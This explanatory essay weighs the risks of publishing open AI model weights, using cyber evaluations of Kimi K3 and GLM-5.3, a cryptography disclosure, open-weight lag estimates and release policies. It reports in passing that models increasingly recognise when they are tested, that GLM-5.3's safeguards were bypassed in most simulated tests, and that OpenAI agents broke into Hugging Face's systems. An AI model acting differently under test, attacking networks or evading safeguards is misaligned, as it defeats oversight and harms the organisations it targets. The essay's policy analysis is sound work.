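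Developers already find it hard to rule out that their models could give serious help to people developing weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testing may also be getting less reliable, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

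An inconclusive test is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one, because a company cannot tighten the rules after it has published the weights.

In July 2026, Meta placed its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 at the high risk level before mitigations and at moderate or lower after them, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. As with the first Muse Spark, this result is for a hosted model, so it doesn't show how safe the weights alone would be.

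### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

Open models have improved quickly at hacking since gpt-oss. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights the company was about to publish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results.

One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 (the best open model at hacking a month earlier) reached step 11, and the best American closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

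Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. It scored 32% on a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, the most serious outcome, but the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. But the testers did not fine-tune Kimi K3 to make it better at hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and they didn't need to remove its safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In August 2025, neither o3 nor a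 specially trained gpt-oss could complete much easier exercises without hints. The change is striking, even though the two studies used different networks.

Defenders can use open models too. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting systems such as voting and public benefits from AI-assisted hacking. His point is fair, especially for organisations that can't send sensitive code to an outside company. But defenders still have to repair every flaw they find. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

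### The cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI could not fix in a day

A case from December 2026 shows how long such repairs can take. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

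The companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

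If one of the companies had already published its model's weights, anyone with enough computing power and expertise could have used the model to look for the same weaknesses, and the new safeguards would not have stopped them. The companies have not revealed how much expert guidance the models needed, so it is hard to know how many people could have succeeded. But both companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that success did not depend on a peculiarity of one model. The repair will take these two companies months, even though they treat it as urgent, and will probably take most other organisations longer.

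Keeping the weights also let the companies decide what to publish about each discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone at risk. In December the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, and the companies withheld the details. A developer that publishes weights gives up this choice for everything the model can discover, including things the developer has not yet thought to test for.

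Secrecy may not last, however. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to protect their systems, but opposes slowing research because that would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument applies to open weights, though she was not writing about them. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses next spring, keeping these models closed will have given defenders a few months to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

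## Does one company's restraint help, and where could a line be drawn?

Keeping a model closed delays attackers only until someone else publishes a comparable one. If another company has already published one, attackers can download that instead. Advocates of open release often frame this argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible. Zhang traces the concept to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors.

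The answer depends on the baseline. A model that is good at biology looks more dangerous compared with a search engine than with last month's best open model. Zhang warns that shared baselines are often hard to establish, and Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. The baseline also changes as open models improve.

### How far do open models trail?

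The research institute Epoch AI measured how long capabilities took to appear in an open-weight model after appearing in a closed one. This open-weight lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better.

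That test sets a low bar for open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Open models may be more than six months behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The leading closed models have also improved since May. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The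 Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, had scored 159.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two studies used different tests, so Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

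### A worked example with invented numbers

A rough formula shows why the lag matters:

Added harm ≈ harm per month × months until a comparable open model would appear anyway

Suppose misuse of a model's open weights would cause 10 units of harm a month. If the model is behind the best open one, publishing it adds no harm, because attackers could do the same damage with the other model. If it is six months ahead, publishing it gives attackers its capabilities six months sooner and adds 10 × 6 = 60 units. Misuse of a stronger model would probably also cause more harm each month, which would raise that figure.

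"Others already have it" is therefore a good argument for publishing a second-rank model but a poor one for publishing the strongest, because nobody else has published anything comparable. The claim that others will have it soon is a forecast, and if every company relies on it, each is using the others' expected releases to justify its own.

The formula treats harm per month as constant, but defenders find and repair flaws over time. A delay removes the months when they are least prepared, so a long-run average would understate the harm it prevents. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

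Anthropic tried to use that time. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, can also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restraint was worthwhile. Still, the defenders seem to have had a head start of about four months. It may have been longer, because if Barry's count runs from GLM-5.3's release, the model matches closed models from early in the year, before Mythos Preview.

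After finding a flaw, defenders still have to get the fix to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders who deliver fixes slowly can lose much of the benefit of a delayed model release.

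When the British and American testers tried Kimi K3, an open model, on their simulated attack in July 2026, it completed much less of the attack than the best closed models did. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing a month earlier that open models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

The formula also leaves out the effect of a release on other developers. A company that is behind can build on a rival's published weights, so one release may lead to the next dangerous model sooner. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, which would slow the leaders down. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. A release could both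 help the companies behind and discourage spending by those in front.

Finally, small additions can build up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. If ten companies each publish a model one month ahead of the last, each adds only 10 units by the formula, but together they move open models forward by ten months.

### Applying the formula to Meta

Lambert rates Muse Spark Open somewhat better than GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Its lag is therefore about zero, and so is the added harm, unless the model is unusually good at something dangerous that general scores don't measure. Lambert also says that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Some of those extra users might misuse the model, but criminals probably care less than companies do about where a model comes from.

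Muse Wonder is close to the best closed models. If Meta published it, attackers could have its abilities perhaps four to ten months earlier than otherwise, which at the invented rate means 40 to 100 units of harm. Meta opened the weaker model and kept the stronger one closed, which is what a company concerned about marginal risk would do, whatever Meta's motives were.

### Would closed American models leave the world to China?

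A common reply is that restraint by American companies gives influence to Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models, and many can't afford to depend on proprietary systems, so they will build on open ones. Shutting down American open-weight development might not slow China, but it would steer these users towards Chinese models.

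There is some evidence for this. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, as Lawfare recounts. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open model adapted from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The city presumably began that work before the order and so wasn't responding to it, but the case shows that public bodies already build on Chinese weights.

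The argument supports publishing good American models as open weights, but not the best ones. Rio needed a model it could adapt, and Qwen was good enough. If Western models win more users at equal performance, as Lambert says, American companies can compete by matching the best Chinese open model. Under the formula, releasing a model of that strength adds little harm. The argument would support publishing the strongest American models only if Chinese laboratories published equally strong ones.

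Some Chinese laboratories still publish the weights of their strongest models. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3 and Zhipu with GLM-5.3, although neither had released a successor by mid-October. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models, but Epoch's data list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Chinese companies therefore face the same choice as Meta, and they don't all choose the same way.

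### Setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities

A company could publish every model below some level of dangerous capability and keep the rest closed. Tse and colleagues proposed a version of this in November 2026, in a framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They set the threshold lower for open models than for hosted ones, because a host's controls disappear on release. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it through fine-tuning, and then place it in one of three zones:

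- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating whether to publish the weights.
- Red: the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, such as in biology or hacking. The developer suspends the release.

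How closely to examine a model depends on how capable it is compared with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below them needs only light checks.

The main weakness is that no test settles which zone a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues ask developers for a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, who might misuse it, the setting in which they would do so, and society's capacity to absorb the harm. Two careful developers could disagree, and a developer in a hurry to publish could pick the convenient answer. Society's capacity is especially hard to apply because it varies between countries, and people in all of them can download the model. Basing the strictness of checks on how far a model trails the best closed models is also risky, because a model that is dangerous today will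 eventually fall well behind them without becoming any safer.

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Zhipu first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages may have given some defenders useful warning, but it did not make the published weights hard to misuse.

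A threshold also binds only the company that adopts it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. It proposes that companies open advanced models only when credible evidence shows they can mitigate the risks. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but since current tests can't show that a model is safe, a strict reading could keep the strongest models closed indefinitely.

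### Publishing after a delay

A company could instead publish each model after a fixed period, or once it has a better one. Meta came close to this with Muse Spark Open. Outsiders can check a date much more easily than an overall judgement, and users still get a capable model. If the delay is at least as long as the open-weight lag, publishing adds little harm according to the formula.

But waiting doesn't make a model safe unless defenders use the time. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until 2027 just to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems. Preparing for a new biological threat could take even longer. A company could release the model when repairs are finished instead of on a set date, but it would then have to judge when the repairs were good enough.

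Waiting until someone else has published a comparable model has a different weakness, because it relies on a less cautious company to go first. If every company followed this rule, the delay would never end and nobody would publish the strongest models, which critics of open release would welcome.

### Structured access, and keeping the weights from thieves

With structured access, a company can give some users more access than others without publishing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two sets of safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company that releases open weights can't make this distinction, because everyone downloads the same weights.

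Some defenders will be left out, however, because an organisation under attack may not have time to apply for special access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A critic quoted in the same article thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

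Structured access also means that users can lose a model because of a government order, as happened in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. But the order cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. If that concern was justified, the government could not have limited the damage had the models been open.

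Keeping weights closed helps only if nobody steals them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most determined operations by the most capable states. A company could stop ordinary criminals and still lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service. Theft would probably spread a model less widely than publication, since the thief would have reason to keep it secret, but the public would get none of the benefits of openness.

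Competitors can also distill a closed model, which means training their own model on its answers to copy some of its abilities without stealing the weights. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude and added new protections. The more such attempts succeed, the more they shorten the lag and reduce the value of restraint.

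### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53, which covers documentation and transparency. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption does not apply to models classified as carrying systemic risk, as frontier releases tend to be. A company that opens such a model therefore has to meet obligations that makers of smaller open models do not, but these obligations do not ban it from publishing the weights.

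In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq, the order is voluntary and authorises no mandatory licensing. The White House showed companies the accompanying framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and does not restrict open models after release. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that open models might later face review if they make a breakthrough in capability. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

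If Axios is right, the government asks to test powerful models before companies offer them behind safeguards, but not before companies publish them for anyone to alter. Testing matters more for the published models, because a company can still correct a mistake in a model it hosts. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that the government should include them in any risk review it sets up.

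A source told Axios that American officials were still negotiating limits on the use of Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, in January 2025. But Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not used the list to respond to allegations that Chinese open-weight companies had distilled American models on a large scale.

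China may itself restrict what its laboratories publish. In June, officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including the option of keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned they would lose users abroad if controls were tightened.

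The draft that followed on 16 October was milder than the strictest option. It covers 23 AI technologies and the deployment of restricted models overseas, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available, but their successors might need a licence. If Beijing refused licences for the strongest models, an American company that kept its own model closed would gain more time than it does now before a comparable open model appeared.
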